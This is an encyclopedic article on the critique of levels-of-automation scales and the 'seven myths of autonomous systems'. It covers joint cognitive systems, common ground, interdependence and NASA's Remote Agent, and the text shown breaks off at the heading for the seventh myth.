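# The joint-activity critique of levels of automation and the seven myths of autonomous systems

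## What levels of automation are and what the critics object to

Levels of automation are steps on a scale that ranks how much of a task or decision a machine does in place of a person. In a US Federal Aviation Administration design standard, *Automation* (2003) defines automation as a device or system doing by itself something a person used to do. Many writers call the same kind of scale "levels of autonomy" or simply "levels". Engineers have applied such scales to underwater robots, aircraft, drones and cars.

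The best-known scale has ten steps. It describes a computer that helps a person to make a decision and carry it out:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer lays out all the options.
3. The computer cuts the options down to a shortlist.
4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation once the person agrees.
6. The computer goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action within a set time.
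7. The computer acts, and always reports afterwards.
8. The computer acts, and reports only when the person asks.
9. The computer acts, and itself determines whether to report.
10. The computer decides and does everything, and ignores the person.

A navigation app at level 3, for example, offers the driver a few routes. At level 5 it proposes a detour and switches to it if the driver taps "yes", and at level 6 it switches unless the driver taps "no" in time. At level 8 it changes the route and tells the driver only if they ask.

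*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) set out the scale in a 188-page review of how people control underwater vehicles from a distance. A robot that could do such work alone could not yet be built, and intermediate levels of automation promised some of the same benefits. Most people know the scale from a much shorter version, with one line per level, in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The 2000 model also applied the levels separately to four types of activity (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting), so that one system could rank high on acquiring information and low on acting.

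The short list leaves out part of the original three-page table, whose title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, point out that researchers later applied the table more broadly, to whole activities of teams of people and machines. They also quote Sheridan's remark in 2000 that others had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected.

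### Function allocation and the Fitts list

Levels of automation are one answer to the older problem of function allocation, or deciding which tasks go to the human and which to the machine. The classic text on this problem, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951), gathered the judgment of ten psychologists on what future air traffic controllers and pilots should do and what they should leave to equipment. To get a general answer, the group compared people with the machines of the day.

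The group thought people were better at detecting faint light and sound, perceiving patterns and improvising. People were also better at storing a great deal of information for years and recalling the relevant part, reasoning from particular cases to a general rule, and exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding fast, applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it completely, deduction and calculation, and doing many things at once. Engineers still call this comparison the Fitts list, or MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". The group warned that nobody could foresee what machines might be built to do, and computers now routinely perceive patterns, which the list counted as a human strength.

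The 1951 report also contains a rough forerunner of the levels. It describes four possible control systems, from most to least automated: fully automatic control with no human operators, automatic control with a human monitor, semi-automatic machinery with people performing certain critical functions, and primary control by people, with better displays and computers to help them.

Fitts and colleagues strongly doubted that people could monitor machines well. People who have nothing to do for long stretches grow bored and inattentive, and sometimes fall asleep. A controller who has not been following the traffic cannot make sensible decisions when the equipment fails. The report therefore recommends, as a working principle, that machines should monitor people. Fitts and colleagues already saw that giving a task to a machine could make the human's remaining job worse, and that the Fitts list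 of relative strengths would not by itself settle who should do what.

Later designers dropped the assumption that the division of labour had to be permanent. They built systems in which tasks could pass between person and machine during the work, under names such as adaptive automation, adjustable autonomy and dynamic task allocation. Johnson and colleagues accept that this was more flexible, but argue that these approaches still used the levels as their standard. Instead of fixing the level in advance, the designer now had the system choose it at run time.

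### Taskwork and teamwork

The critics' objection depends on the distinction between taskwork, which is doing the job itself, and teamwork, which is coordinating with others who are doing it. Suppose one member of a household drives to the shops. Driving and buying are taskwork. Offering to collect someone else's prescription on the way and messaging home about running late are teamwork. The shopping would get done without the teamwork, but the household would run less well.

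From level 5 of the ten-level scale upward, the computer's taskwork hardly changes. It finds the options, picks one and carries it out. The levels differ in whether the computer waits for approval, leaves time for a veto, or reports afterwards, all of which is teamwork. The scale puts both kinds of work on a single line, which Johnson and colleagues describe as mixing apples and oranges.

The 1951 report describes a case in which new equipment disrupted teamwork, although nothing had been automated and the division of tasks on paper had not changed. Air-route control centres had introduced new boards for tracking the progress of flights, and most centres arranged them so that the controller's assistant could not see what the controller was doing. The assistant therefore could not help with important parts of the work and learned little of the controller's job by being there. Fitts and colleagues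 expected that the aviation authorities might soon have to open special schools to replace the training that the older boards had allowed.

### The critique and where it came from

Critics object that a level records how much of a task the machine does, and so encourages designers to treat the machine as a replacement for a person, one task at a time. They call the underlying belief the substitution myth, the idea that a machine can take over a human task without otherwise changing the work. In fact the operator acquires new tasks, such as monitoring the machine. *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement* (Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues, 2018) explains this for general readers. The critics argue that how well the work goes then depends on interdependence, meaning the relationships that people and machines rely on to manage what each needs from the other, and a number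 from one to ten doesn't describe those relationships. A higher number also doesn't reliably mean that the machine has more power. At level 3 the computer only draws up a shortlist, but if the person has no other way to learn what the options are, the computer may already have determined the choice. Johnson and colleagues conclude that levels are incomplete and insufficient as a model for designing teams of people and machines.

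Parasuraman and colleagues, who created the scale, start from the premise that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it, so they do not hold the substitution myth, at least in its crude form. They give this premise as a reason for choosing levels with care. The disagreement is therefore narrower than the critics' language sometimes suggests. The critics also expect automation to change the human's work, but the two sides disagree on whether a scale of levels helps a designer anticipate the change or draws attention away from it.

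The critique took shape over three decades. Erik Hollnagel and David Woods founded the field behind it with *Cognitive Systems Engineering* (1983). In the republished paper, Hollnagel and Woods (1999) contrasted traditional studies of people and machines, which worked mainly on the physical and physiological level, with their own interest in how people and machines perceive and decide together. Woods, at Ohio State University, later studied capable machines that fail to communicate what they are doing, which he calls "strong silent automation".

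Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) turned to what a machine would need to work as a member of a team. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, they derived requirements for machines from the way people coordinate with each other. For example, a machine should be predictable to its partners, be open to direction from them, and help keep down the time and effort that coordination takes. Gary Klein had led earlier work on coordination among people. Three of his co-authors worked at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, which became the centre of the critique. Jeffrey Bradshaw studies software agents and how people can adjust the agents' autonomy, Robert Hoffman works on computing designed around human needs, and Paul Feltovich has studied how designers oversimplify complex systems.

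Matthew Johnson, a robotics researcher at the same institute, led the 2011 paper, which proposes an alternative called coactive design. It organises a design around interdependence, whereas earlier methods started from the machine's independence. The critique gained official support from *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives independent advice to the Secretary of Defense. The report urged the US Department of Defense to replace levels with a different framework. It prompted Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues to write *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), which restates the whole critique as a list of seven mistaken beliefs, including the belief that levels are useful.

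The critics are a fairly small group. The papers of 2004, 2011 and 2013 all appeared in one department of the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems*. Hoffman co-wrote them and was one of the department's editors. The papers are essays that argue from examples and earlier studies and report no new experiments. They may still be right, but their agreement should not count as three independent findings.

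### Three views of levels

The critics want to replace levels with an analysis of interdependence. For example, when a computer selects an action for a person to approve, a designer who follows Johnson and colleagues would ask what the person needs from the computer, such as the reasoning behind the choice and how confident the computer is in it. The designer would also ask what the computer needs from the person, such as preferences and limits on what it may do. The answers shape the design, and it matters little whether the result is classified as level 5 or level 6.

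Others would keep levels as a useful description. Parasuraman and colleagues offer theirs as a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far, and the FAA standard includes a list of levels in its guidance for designers. Researchers who use such scales have also debated them. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* describes a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, which David Kaber of North Carolina State University opened by examining what these frameworks assume. Defenders of the original scale can add that the 1978 table, unlike its famous summary, had a column for what the human does. Sheridan and Verplank also predicted that better computers would increase the need for good interaction between people and machines, which is close to the critics' own view.

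The remaining view, which Bradshaw and colleagues count among their myths, is that capable machines will make the whole question moot. On this view, once a machine can do the entire job, there is nobody left to coordinate with, so neither a scale of levels nor an analysis of interdependence has much to describe. The idea is at least as old as the fully automatic control system in the 1951 report, which would have left specialists in human work with only production and maintenance to study. Bradshaw and colleagues grant that keeping people out of the work can be a sensible goal in some settings, such as certain manufacturing jobs. But in 2013 they predicted that even the brightest machines would remain limited in generality for the foreseeable future. They also argue that a colleague who does every task perfectly alone but cannot coordinate with anyone is a serious problem for a group whose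 goals keep shifting, and this argument applies however capable machines become.

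## The theory behind the critique: joint cognitive systems and joint activity

The critique of levels of automation draws on two bodies of theory. The theory of joint cognitive systems came out of work on control rooms and cockpits, and its central idea is that an engineer should study the person and the machine together as a single unit. The theory of joint activity began in linguistics, with the question of how two people hold a conversation.

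### Joint cognitive systems

Hollnagel and Woods start from the cognitive system, an adaptive system that uses knowledge of itself and its surroundings to plan and change its actions. People are cognitive systems. Flach (2017), in *Engineering ‘Cognitive Systems’*, quotes Hollnagel and Woods as saying that machines are "potentially if not actually" cognitive systems and that a person and machine, regarded as a whole, definitely are one. This whole is a joint cognitive system, in which people and machines are treated as one unit that perceives, decides and acts.

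A joint cognitive system can be a person using a tool or two people working together, but not a person alone. Following Hollnagel and Woods, the analyst draws the system's boundary according to its purpose. If the purpose is to land one aircraft, the system might be two pilots and their instruments. If the purpose is to keep apart all the aircraft near an airport, the system also includes the controllers and their radar.

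Flach prefers this unit because what matters most about such a system can't be found in any of its parts, just as a sports team is more than a collection of players. Woods (1985), in *Cognitive Technologies*, gives a more practical argument, using an imaginary computer consultant of the kind then coming onto the market. The program asks for data and works out an answer, which the user accepts or overrides. Its builders judge it by whether its answers are usually correct. Woods looks instead at the job left to the user, who must fetch the data and catch the program's mistakes. The builders have given little thought to whether a person can do that job well.

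Woods expected several problems. The user is still responsible for the outcome but in practice can only accept or reject the computer's answer. Some users will find reasons to reject everything, and others will accept everything because the consequences of wrongly overruling the computer would be too serious for them. Users also need expertise to catch mistakes, and they may lose it when they no longer solve problems themselves. Woods quotes an account of chip design in which a program lays out the circuit but leaves five wires for an engineer to connect. The engineer doesn't know why the program put anything where it did, and so has to rethink the whole layout.

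Woods argues that the human and machine should be designed and judged as a pair, and that the pair should do better than either could alone. He cites mathematical models of an automatic alarm followed by a human decision maker, in which the two together can do better or worse than the alarm alone. Even a sensitive alarm is much less useful to the human if it is biased towards or against reporting certain events.

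### What changes when something goes wrong

In 1796 the astronomer Maskelyne fired his assistant, Kinnebrook, because their observations did not match. Maskelyne looked no further than his assistant for a cause, but another astronomer, Bessel, later studied the case and found systematic factors that made such observations imprecise. Woods and Cook retell the story in *Perspectives on Human Error* because of Bessel's finding.

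At a NATO conference in 1983, Hollnagel doubted that "human error" was an observable phenomenon. In *Cognitive systems*, a review of Hollnagel and Woods's later books, Bade (2008) admits to scoffing at this idea on first reading it but later accepting it.

*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) describes a pattern in several aviation incidents and accidents that shows how changing the unit of analysis changes the explanation. Ice builds up on one wing, reducing lift on that side. The autopilot gradually increases its correction, but nothing in the cockpit shows how much it is correcting. When it nears its limit, the crew have to take over an aircraft that is already in trouble, and they may do so late and badly. An investigator who examines the parts separately finds that the autopilot worked as designed and the crew reacted too slowly,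 whereas one who examines the joint system asks why the only people able to act early had no way of seeing the problem.

Many specialists now accept this way of explaining accidents, at least in principle. *State of science*, a review of research on human error, concludes that the field must move beyond individual error to the failure of systems. But Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of human factors*, still find a widespread tendency to treat people as if they were mechanical parts of a work system. The theory also does not determine where an inquiry should stop. Because the analyst chooses the boundary, an inquiry that has moved from the pilot to the cockpit can move on to the manufacturer and then the regulator.

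### Joint activity among people

The concept of a joint cognitive system helps a designer decide what to look at, but explains little about what the members of a good one do for each other. To fill this gap, the critics turned to Herbert Clark, whose book *Using Language* (1996) analyses conversation as something two people do together. In joint activity, what each party does depends on what the other does, over a sustained series of actions. Clark contrasts a musical solo with a duet. A pianist may play the same notes in both, but in the duet the pianist must also listen, anticipate and adjust. Klein and colleagues point out that two musicians who play the same piece in different rooms are not performing a duet. Similarly, two researchers who each write half of a paper and then join the halves have worked in parallel rather than jointly.

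Klein and colleagues extend Clark's analysis from conversation to relay races, football coaching and driving in traffic, and then to machines. They argue that joint activity begins with a usually unspoken agreement, which they call the Basic Compact. In one of their examples, Bob doesn't know the way home from a party and arranges to follow Alice's car. Alice then has to slow down, avoid weaving through traffic and give up a shorter route that would be hard to follow. Each has to tell the other before dropping out and correct any misunderstanding they notice. If a mutual friend makes the arrangement for them, it becomes fragile because Bob isn't sure that Alice agreed. When she turns down several side streets, he may conclude that she is lost and stop following her.

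The parties must also be able to predict each other. In a relay race, the waiting runner starts to accelerate before the baton arrives, and so must judge how fast a tiring teammate is coming. Each party must also be able to redirect the other when conditions change. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, had already asked designers to let users see what a machine is doing and redirect it.

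Prediction depends largely on common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that parties share and rely on when they coordinate. It comes from what they knew beforehand, what has happened since they started, and what they can see of the current state of the work. With enough common ground, they can communicate in few words. For example, when a relay runner shouts "stick", the teammate knows to reach back with an open hand. The parties must constantly maintain common ground because they keep seeing different things and interpreting them differently.

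### How common ground breaks down

Klein and colleagues think one kind of breakdown is especially common, in which one person wrongly believes that a colleague knows something. The colleague doesn't realize they are supposed to know it, so they never ask. The first person takes the silence as a sign that all is well, and misreads whatever the colleague does next.

They describe a flight simulator session in which researchers introduced a fuel leak in one wing. The crew suspected a faulty gauge. The captain reasoned that a real leak would make that wing lighter and the aircraft harder to handle, and asked the first officer, who was flying, "Are you having any trouble?" The first officer said no. The aircraft was handling poorly, but the first officer was managing to keep it level and assumed the others already knew about the leak. The crew took another ten minutes to work out that they were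 losing fuel.

Clark describes a ladder of steps in which the recipient of a message must attend to it, perceive what it contains and understand it before acting on it. If someone acts on a message, the sender can usually infer that they read it. Inferring that someone will act on a message because they have read it is risky, and technology can encourage that inference. During an army exercise, a brigade commander saw an important event appear on a large display shared by the whole staff. The display gave no sign of whether a particular staff member had noticed the event, so the commander couldn't assume common ground and radioed the staff member to point it out.

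Klein and colleagues describe a study of cockpit automation in which the same thing happens between a person and a machine. A pilot enters the altitude limits for an approach to one runway. Air traffic control then switches the aircraft to the parallel runway, and the pilot enters the change. A human co-pilot would know that the altitude limits still applied, but the flight computer deletes them, and the only sign is that two indications disappear from the display. Of 18 experienced pilots in the simulation, 4 never noticed or understood what had happened, 12 noticed too late to keep the aircraft within the limits, and 2 recovered in time.

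The computer had followed its instructions exactly, but the pilots mistakenly assumed it understood what any colleague would have understood. Hollnagel and Woods had observed that the operator has a model of the machine and the machine has an "image" of the operator, and that the designer must make this image fit the real user. The image in this cockpit was of someone who would re-enter all the limits after changing runway.

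### The ten challenges

The requirements for machines in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* fall into four groups, with the original numbers in brackets:

| What partners need | What the machine or its designers must manage |
|---|---|
| Agreement on the work | Enter into a Basic Compact (1); negotiate goals when the situation changes (7); treat plans as open to revision by everyone involved (8) |
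| Understanding of each other | Model what the others intend and are doing (2); be predictable, and predict others (3); make its own status and intentions obvious (5); interpret signals from others (6) |
| Influence over each other | Accept direction (4) |
| Economy of effort | Help direct attention to what matters (9); help keep down the costs of coordination (10) |

The tenth challenge matters because coordination always takes time and effort. Klein and colleagues distinguish four kinds of coordination cost: waiting for someone else to finish, the effort of handing work over, the waste when some members keep following the old plan after it changes, and the extra difficulty of tracing a fault when many parties are involved. If twenty-four runners shared a 400-metre relay instead of four, each would be fresher, but the team would lose more time handing over the baton than it gained in speed.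 Effort spent early on building common ground makes later communication shorter.

Some of the challenges conflict. A machine that adapts to its operator's habits becomes harder to predict, and the operator may then hesitate to adapt to it. A machine that reveals more about itself takes up more of the operator's attention. Designers usually try to solve this with an alarm that sounds when some quantity crosses a threshold, but an alarm with a fixed threshold tends to interrupt too often or warn too late. Klein and colleagues report more success with tactile signals, which let pilots stay aware of routine changes without interrupting other work. So a designer can't maximise all ten at once, and the list gives no rule for trading one against another.

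### Dependence and interdependence

The papers of 2004 used "interdependence" without defining it closely. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, supply a set of definitions:

- Capacity is everything that a person or machine must have in itself to do an activity competently alone, including knowledge, skills, abilities and resources.
- Dependence exists when a party lacks some of the capacity that an activity requires in a given context.
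- Independence exists when the party has all of it.
- Interdependence is the set of complementary relationships that parties rely on to manage dependencies in joint activity.

Interdependence is hard when one party cannot do a task without the other. For example, a robot that fetches a can of soda must know where the refrigerator is, be able to open the door and grasp the can, and have enough charge in its battery. If it doesn't meet one of these requirements, it depends on someone's help to do the task. Interdependence is soft when a party could do the task alone, but help would make the result better, faster or more reliable, as when a passer-by mentions that it has started to rain. Whether interdependence is hard or soft depends on the standard of success. A slow robot can deliver the soda unaided, but it needs help if the soda has to arrive within thirty seconds.

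On these definitions, a machine can be both independent and interdependent. A robot can have every capacity a task requires and still be in a soft interdependent relationship with the people around it. This matters for the argument about levels of automation because a rise in a machine's independence does not show that its interdependence is falling.

A blind person's relationship with a guide dog shows how meeting one dependency can create another. The person can't see and depends on the dog to lead the way past obstacles. But the dog doesn't know where the person wants to go, so the person has to direct it. This second dependency exists only because the person needs the dog. Johnson and colleagues describe such effects as cascading: the relationship a designer uses to meet one dependency creates another dependency, which may call for a further relationship.

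The theory of joint activity draws partly on the sociologist James Thompson, whose *Organizations in Action* (1967) distinguished three types of interdependence between the units of an organisation. In pooled interdependence, each unit contributes to the whole without dealing directly with the others, like the branches of a bank. In sequential interdependence, one unit's output is another's input, as on an assembly line. In reciprocal interdependence, each unit's output is an input for the other. For example, an airline's maintenance department supplies aircraft that are fit to fly, and flight operations send back aircraft that need maintenance. Thompson matched each type with a way of coordinating: standard rules for pooled work, a schedule for sequential work, and continual mutual adjustment, which takes the most effort, for reciprocal work.

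Joint activity is closest to Thompson's reciprocal type of interdependence. Two researchers who write separate halves of a paper are closer to pooled interdependence, and their work is not joint activity. Johnson and colleagues consider Thompson's types relevant but too coarse for a person and a machine working closely on one task. The types describe how outputs pass from unit to unit, so they don't cover something like a remark about the rain. Thompson's scheme is still a useful caution for the critics, because some work really is pooled or sequential, and rules or a schedule may be all the coordination it needs.

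### From the theory to the critique of levels

In its simplest mathematical form, function allocation is the assignment problem, in which each pairing of a worker with a task has a fixed cost and the best division of labour has the lowest total cost. Johnson and colleagues quote the organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon, who remarked that if one takes the assignment problem literally, "problems of coordination are eliminated". If costs were fixed, giving navigation to the computer would cost the same whoever was flying the aircraft, and nobody would need to coordinate. In joint activity, however, the cost of one assignment depends on the others.

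Each way of dividing the work creates its own coordination tasks. For example, no one has to direct a guide dog until there is a dog. A defender of allocation could say that designers should simply add coordination to the list of tasks, but they would need a new list for every division they consider. A patient designer could draw up all those lists, but would then be doing something close to what the critics recommend. The argument is therefore a strong objection to dividing up the tasks once and for all at the start, but a weaker one to revisiting the division as its effects become clear.

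Levels have the same problem because each one describes a division of labour but leaves most of the resulting coordination unstated. Johnson and colleagues show this in their 2011 paper by examining the functions that Sheridan and Verplank assigned to each party. Only the human can request options, and only the computer can report what it has done. These assignments imply a human supervisor who starts the activity and must watch it. At level 6 the person must follow the work closely enough to stop it in time, yet the table includes no function for stopping it.

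### How much of this is evidence?

Much of the theory consists of definitions, which experiments can't refute. The choice of the joint cognitive system as the unit of analysis, for example, can be unhelpful but not wrong. Johnson and colleagues derive the claim that interdependence must be complementary from the assumption that the parties are already engaged in joint activity, so that claim is also true by definition. Such definitions can still be valuable, and the distinction between independence and interdependence clears up a real confusion, but they don't show that a team designed around them will perform better.

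The evidence for the claims about common ground is uneven. The altitude study is the strongest evidence because it put experienced pilots in a controlled situation and counted what happened. It supports the narrow conclusion that people can badly misjudge what a machine has retained. Most of the other cases describe failures. They show convincingly how a breakdown unfolds, but they can't show how often teams with poor common ground succeed anyway. The claim that good teams differ from great ones in how they handle soft interdependence rests on the researchers' own observations, for which the 2014 paper gives no measurements.

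Applying ideas about human teamwork to machines is also a leap, as Klein and colleagues recognize. They warn that any single analogy can mislead, and compare slavishly imitating human teams to insisting that aircraft flap their wings because birds do. The later models are also limited in scale. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) points out that models of people working with automation tend to assume one person and one machine, whereas a wildfire or a pandemic involves many teams and many linked technologies. An analyst can define a joint cognitive system at any size, but the worked examples are mostly small.

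### Can a machine be party to an agreement?

To enter into the Basic Compact, a machine would have to understand and accept the joint goals and its own role, and signal when it can't or won't go on. Klein and colleagues wrote in 2004 that no automation existing or on the horizon could enter fully into such an agreement. At best, some future machines might take part as a young child or a novice does, taking words too literally and missing much of what is going on. Klein and colleagues report that the computer scientist William Clancey preferred to call such programs assistants, because he thought true collaboration requires the kind of consciousness that lets someone have a project of their own. They sympathised, but kept the language of teamwork because it might help designers avoid unpleasant surprises.

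Part of the 2004 case is out of date. It used recommending the least confusing route as an example of what a machine could not do, because that depends on what a traveller already knows and which landmarks they would recognise. A language model can now ask about both and describe the route accordingly. Better performance doesn't answer Clancey's objection, because it doesn't show that a machine has a project of its own.

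Designers can probably use the theory without answering Clancey. A partner mostly needs the agreement to ensure that the machine warns before it gives up, asks when an instruction is ambiguous, and corrects the mismatch when the two have drifted apart. Engineers can build and test for this behavior whatever they believe about machine minds. But the human loses the assurance that the agreement also covers cases nobody thought of, and the pilots were counting on that when they changed runway. Like the friend who arranges the convoy for Alice and Bob, the flight computer's designers had decided in advance what it would do on the pilots' behalf, and the pilots had never discussed it with them.

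## The seven myths of autonomous systems

The theory of joint activity had been in print for nearly a decade when the Defense Science Board's 2012 report gave the critics a new occasion to apply it. Bradshaw and colleagues wrote their 2013 article for a magazine read by people who build intelligent software and robots, but also with the sponsors of such work in mind. The title alludes to the seven deadly sins because they think each myth, like each sin, leads to others mistakes of its own. They treat the board's report as support for their views, but one of the four, David Woods, had served on the task force that wrote it.

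These are the seven myths, each with the main reason they give for rejecting it:

1. **Autonomy is a single quantity.** The word covers both self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to do a task without help, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control while it does the task.
2. **Levels of autonomy are a sound scientific basis for development roadmaps.** A mission consists of many functions that change and overlap, and people and machines can divide each one differently.
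3. **Autonomy is a widget that builders can add to a machine.** What looks like autonomy comes from the interaction between the machine, the work and the situation.
4. **Autonomous systems are autonomous.** No machine, and no person, can perform competently in every task and situation.
5. **Full autonomy, once achieved, removes the need for people and machines to collaborate.** People pursuing shifting goals together need partners who can coordinate as well as do tasks.
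6. **More autonomous machines simply replace or multiply human ability.** Any kind of help changes the task, and so changes what people have to know and do.
7. **Full autonomy is possible and always desirable.** Full autonomy in the usual sense is barely possible, and more automation brings costs as well as benefits.

The myths overlap. Bradshaw and colleagues remark that anyone who has rejected the first should need little persuading to reject the second, and that they discuss levels separately only because so many people believe in them.

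### Myth 2: levels as a basis for roadmaps

Levels of autonomy seem well suited to a roadmap, which sets out the capabilities an organisation wants to develop and in what order. A military service can aim for level 5 in one programme and level 7 in the next. Bradshaw and colleagues quote the board's case against using levels this way and add seven objections, six of which Johnson and colleagues had argued at greater length in 2011. Some of the seven would rule out any single scale of autonomy, while others apply only when people use a scale badly.

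They object first that levels lump teamwork together with taskwork and, within taskwork, reasoning with decisions and actions. Parasuraman and colleagues had tried to fix this by rating four types of activity separately. Johnson and colleagues replied that separate ratings only show how much the differences matter, and still leave out how the activities depend on each other. That seems half right. Separate ratings avoid the lumping, but only by giving up the single number, so the objection defeats an overall score but not a set of scores.

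The charge that levels do not form a consistent order is more serious. Johnson and colleagues show that a machine at level 6 can count as semi-autonomous, because it sits near the middle of the scale, or as fully autonomous, because it can do all the taskwork and so is fully self-sufficient. It can also count as not autonomous at all, because in their version of the level it acts only when the human asks and so has no self-directedness.

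Two machines can be just as hard to compare. Imagine a delivery robot that can cross a city unaided but must wait for an operator to approve each trip. A second robot chooses when to leave and which way to go, but often gets stuck at kerbs and needs someone to free it. Suppose the first scores 9 out of 10 for self-sufficiency and 2 for self-directedness, and the second scores 3 and 8. Neither is ahead on both counts, so ranking them requires deciding how much each quality matters, and nothing about the robots determines that. In a weighted average, the first robot comes out as more autonomous if self-sufficiency has more than half the weight, and the second does if it has less.

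Any single scale of overall autonomy depends on an unstated choice of this kind, so this objection would rule out all such scales. A scale that ranks only the computer's authority to act can avoid the objection, because waiting for approval, acting unless vetoed and acting without asking do run from less authority to more.

The next objection is that autonomy depends on the task and its setting. Johnson and colleagues use the example of the Urban Challenge, a contest in which driverless cars had to navigate a set course. A car could be fully autonomous at this and still be unable to fetch the groceries. Some entries could follow a road but not deal with traffic, so they were semi-autonomous, but redefining the task as following an empty road makes them fully autonomous. An engineer can call almost any machine fully autonomous by making the task small enough. This is a good reason to distrust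 a rating given on its own, but people who use a scale can meet the objection by stating the task and conditions beside each rating.

Bradshaw and colleagues also think that levels encourage people to oversimplify, for example by treating work as a sequence when much of it happens at once. On the ten-level scale, the computer finds options, picks one, acts and reports, but a real crew and its equipment do many of these things at the same time. This is a claim about how designers think, and neither the 2011 nor the 2013 article offers evidence that designers who use levels think more sequentially than those who don't. A careful designer could use a scale without oversimplifying in this way.

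The fifth objection is that levels are insufficient for current and future problems, many of which concern teamwork. A machine's level does not show whether it is predictable or accepts direction. Johnson and colleagues overreach when they write that the ten challenges for team players "deny the intrinsic validity of any levels of autonomy concept". A speedometer is valid even though it doesn't show how much fuel is left. The objection is sound against anyone who thinks levels are all a designer needs, but Parasuraman and colleagues had told designers to evaluate human performance as well.

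The complaint that levels are not "human-centered" was the only one new to the list in 2013, and it is probably the weakest. Bradshaw and colleagues were responding to a 2007 survey of human-robot interaction, in which Goodrich and Schultz called levels perhaps the most strongly human-centred use of the concept of autonomy. They argue that if this were true, nobody would have to repeat that technology should be usable, useful, understandable and observable. But designers would have to state those requirements separately whatever scale they used. The survey's praise does still look odd, since the short list of levels describes only what the computer does.

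The last objection is that levels give designers little guidance. According to Johnson and colleagues, a designer choosing between two levels has to build and try both to compare them. Older methods of function allocation were supposed to provide predictions, but Jamieson and Skraaning cite a 1985 criticism that those methods assumed designers would have a lot of data on human performance, calibrated to the conditions of each new design.

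Johnson and colleagues expect more from an analysis of interdependence. If a computer that used to select an option on request now selects one unprompted, their analysis shows that the person loses a way of directing the computer and no longer sees the options. It doesn't show how much either loss matters, which the designer still has to find out by building and testing. Better data would make levels more useful too, so this objection is no reason to reject scales in general.

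These objections apply more strongly to a roadmap than to a description. People can describe one machine at one moment as long as they agree on what "level 5" means. A roadmap also requires level 6 to be a further technical achievement, but the Defense Science Board found that people often misread the levels as steps of increasing difficulty. To move a navigation app from level 5 to level 6, for example, a programmer only has to replace its request for approval with a countdown. Making the app find better detours is much harder, yet years of that work would leave it at the same level.

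### Myth 5: full autonomy and collaboration

Bradshaw and colleagues trace the fifth myth to early projects in which machines had to work without people. Their example is Remote Agent, NASA software designed to run spacecraft so far from Earth that instructions could arrive too late. They mention it only as a source of the ambition to remove people, but its later history supports their case better than anything they report about it.

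Mission controllers normally send a spacecraft a timed sequence of dozens or hundreds of commands. Remote Agent worked from goals instead. *Remote Agent Experiment Validation* gives the example of telling it to photograph certain asteroids during the next week and thrust 90% of the time. A planning program turned the goals into a schedule, and an executive program issued the commands. A third program inferred the state of the hardware and suggested repairs when something failed. If no repair worked, the executive put the spacecraft into a safe state and asked for a new plan.

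In October 1995 a software prototype took a simulated spacecraft into orbit around Saturn within a limited time, replanning after a wide variety of failures. This success won it a place on Deep Space 1, a probe for testing new technology. Pell, Sawyer and colleagues explain in *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent* that they first tried to automate as much as possible, but had to extend the design once they began working with ground operators. They gave the operators and the software a shared long-range plan that the operators could update. Operators could send anything from a broad goal to a single timed command, and could follow the spacecraft in as much or as little detail as they wanted. They could also correct the software's information about the spacecraft, for instance by telling it that a sensor was faulty.

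The flight test in May 1999 also needed people. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes how the mission's managers changed the requirements about two months beforehand. They wanted the camera left on because they worried about thermal effects, and only about twelve hours of thrusting so that the probe would stay on course for an asteroid. The team replaced a six-day test with a two-day one.

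Remote Agent controlled the spacecraft for nearly a day and resolved a simulated instrument failure, according to SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999). Then the team noticed that it had not shut down the ion engine as expected. The test ended early, with about 70% of its objectives met. The team wrote a six-hour test to cover the rest and ran it a little over two days later. The software had then achieved all of the objectives, according to *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log*.

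Some of this help may have been needed only because the software was new. A mature version might not have stalled, and operators who trusted it might have watched it less closely. But the plan changed late because the managers had learned something about what they wanted, and someone had to tell Remote Agent that, however well it could plan. The engineers also didn't share the critics' dislike of levels. *Remote Agent Experiment Validation* describes software that can run at "different levels of autonomy", meaning that operators could step in with immediate commands when they needed to.

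Bradshaw and colleagues' other example is the US Navy. They say that its "Human Systems Integration" program began from a belief that more autonomous machines would let the Navy run large ships with smaller crews, saving on salaries, the largest cost of such systems. They object that engineers usually developed the machines without thinking enough about how people and machines in a team depend on each other. However, they cite no source for the belief behind the program and don't report crew sizes or what happened on the ships, so the example shows at most why a navy would find the myth attractive.

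The main argument is a comparison between a capable machine and a colleague who does every task well alone but cannot coordinate with anyone. It is a good argument about teams. For example, a flawless navigation computer could still cause trouble if it changed a ship's course without warning the crew on deck. The comparison shows that a capable machine needs to coordinate with people when they remain in the work, but it leaves open whether they have to remain.

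As evidence that people remain involved, Bradshaw and colleagues point out that nearly all the most challenging deployments so far, including military drones, Mars rovers and disaster-inspection robots, relied on human experts. They add that the experts did more than make up for the machines' limitations, because joint work with people was, "or should have been", part of the mission itself. With "should have been", they move from reporting how the missions worked to recommending how they should have worked, and the record of deployments can't establish that recommendation.

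They also allow an exception for some jobs in industrial manufacturing, without explaining what sets those jobs apart. The most likely explanation is that the goals stay fixed and engineers decided in advance where the work passes from one machine to the next. If so, the fifth myth is true of some work, and the dispute is about how much work that is.

### Myth 7: possible and always desirable

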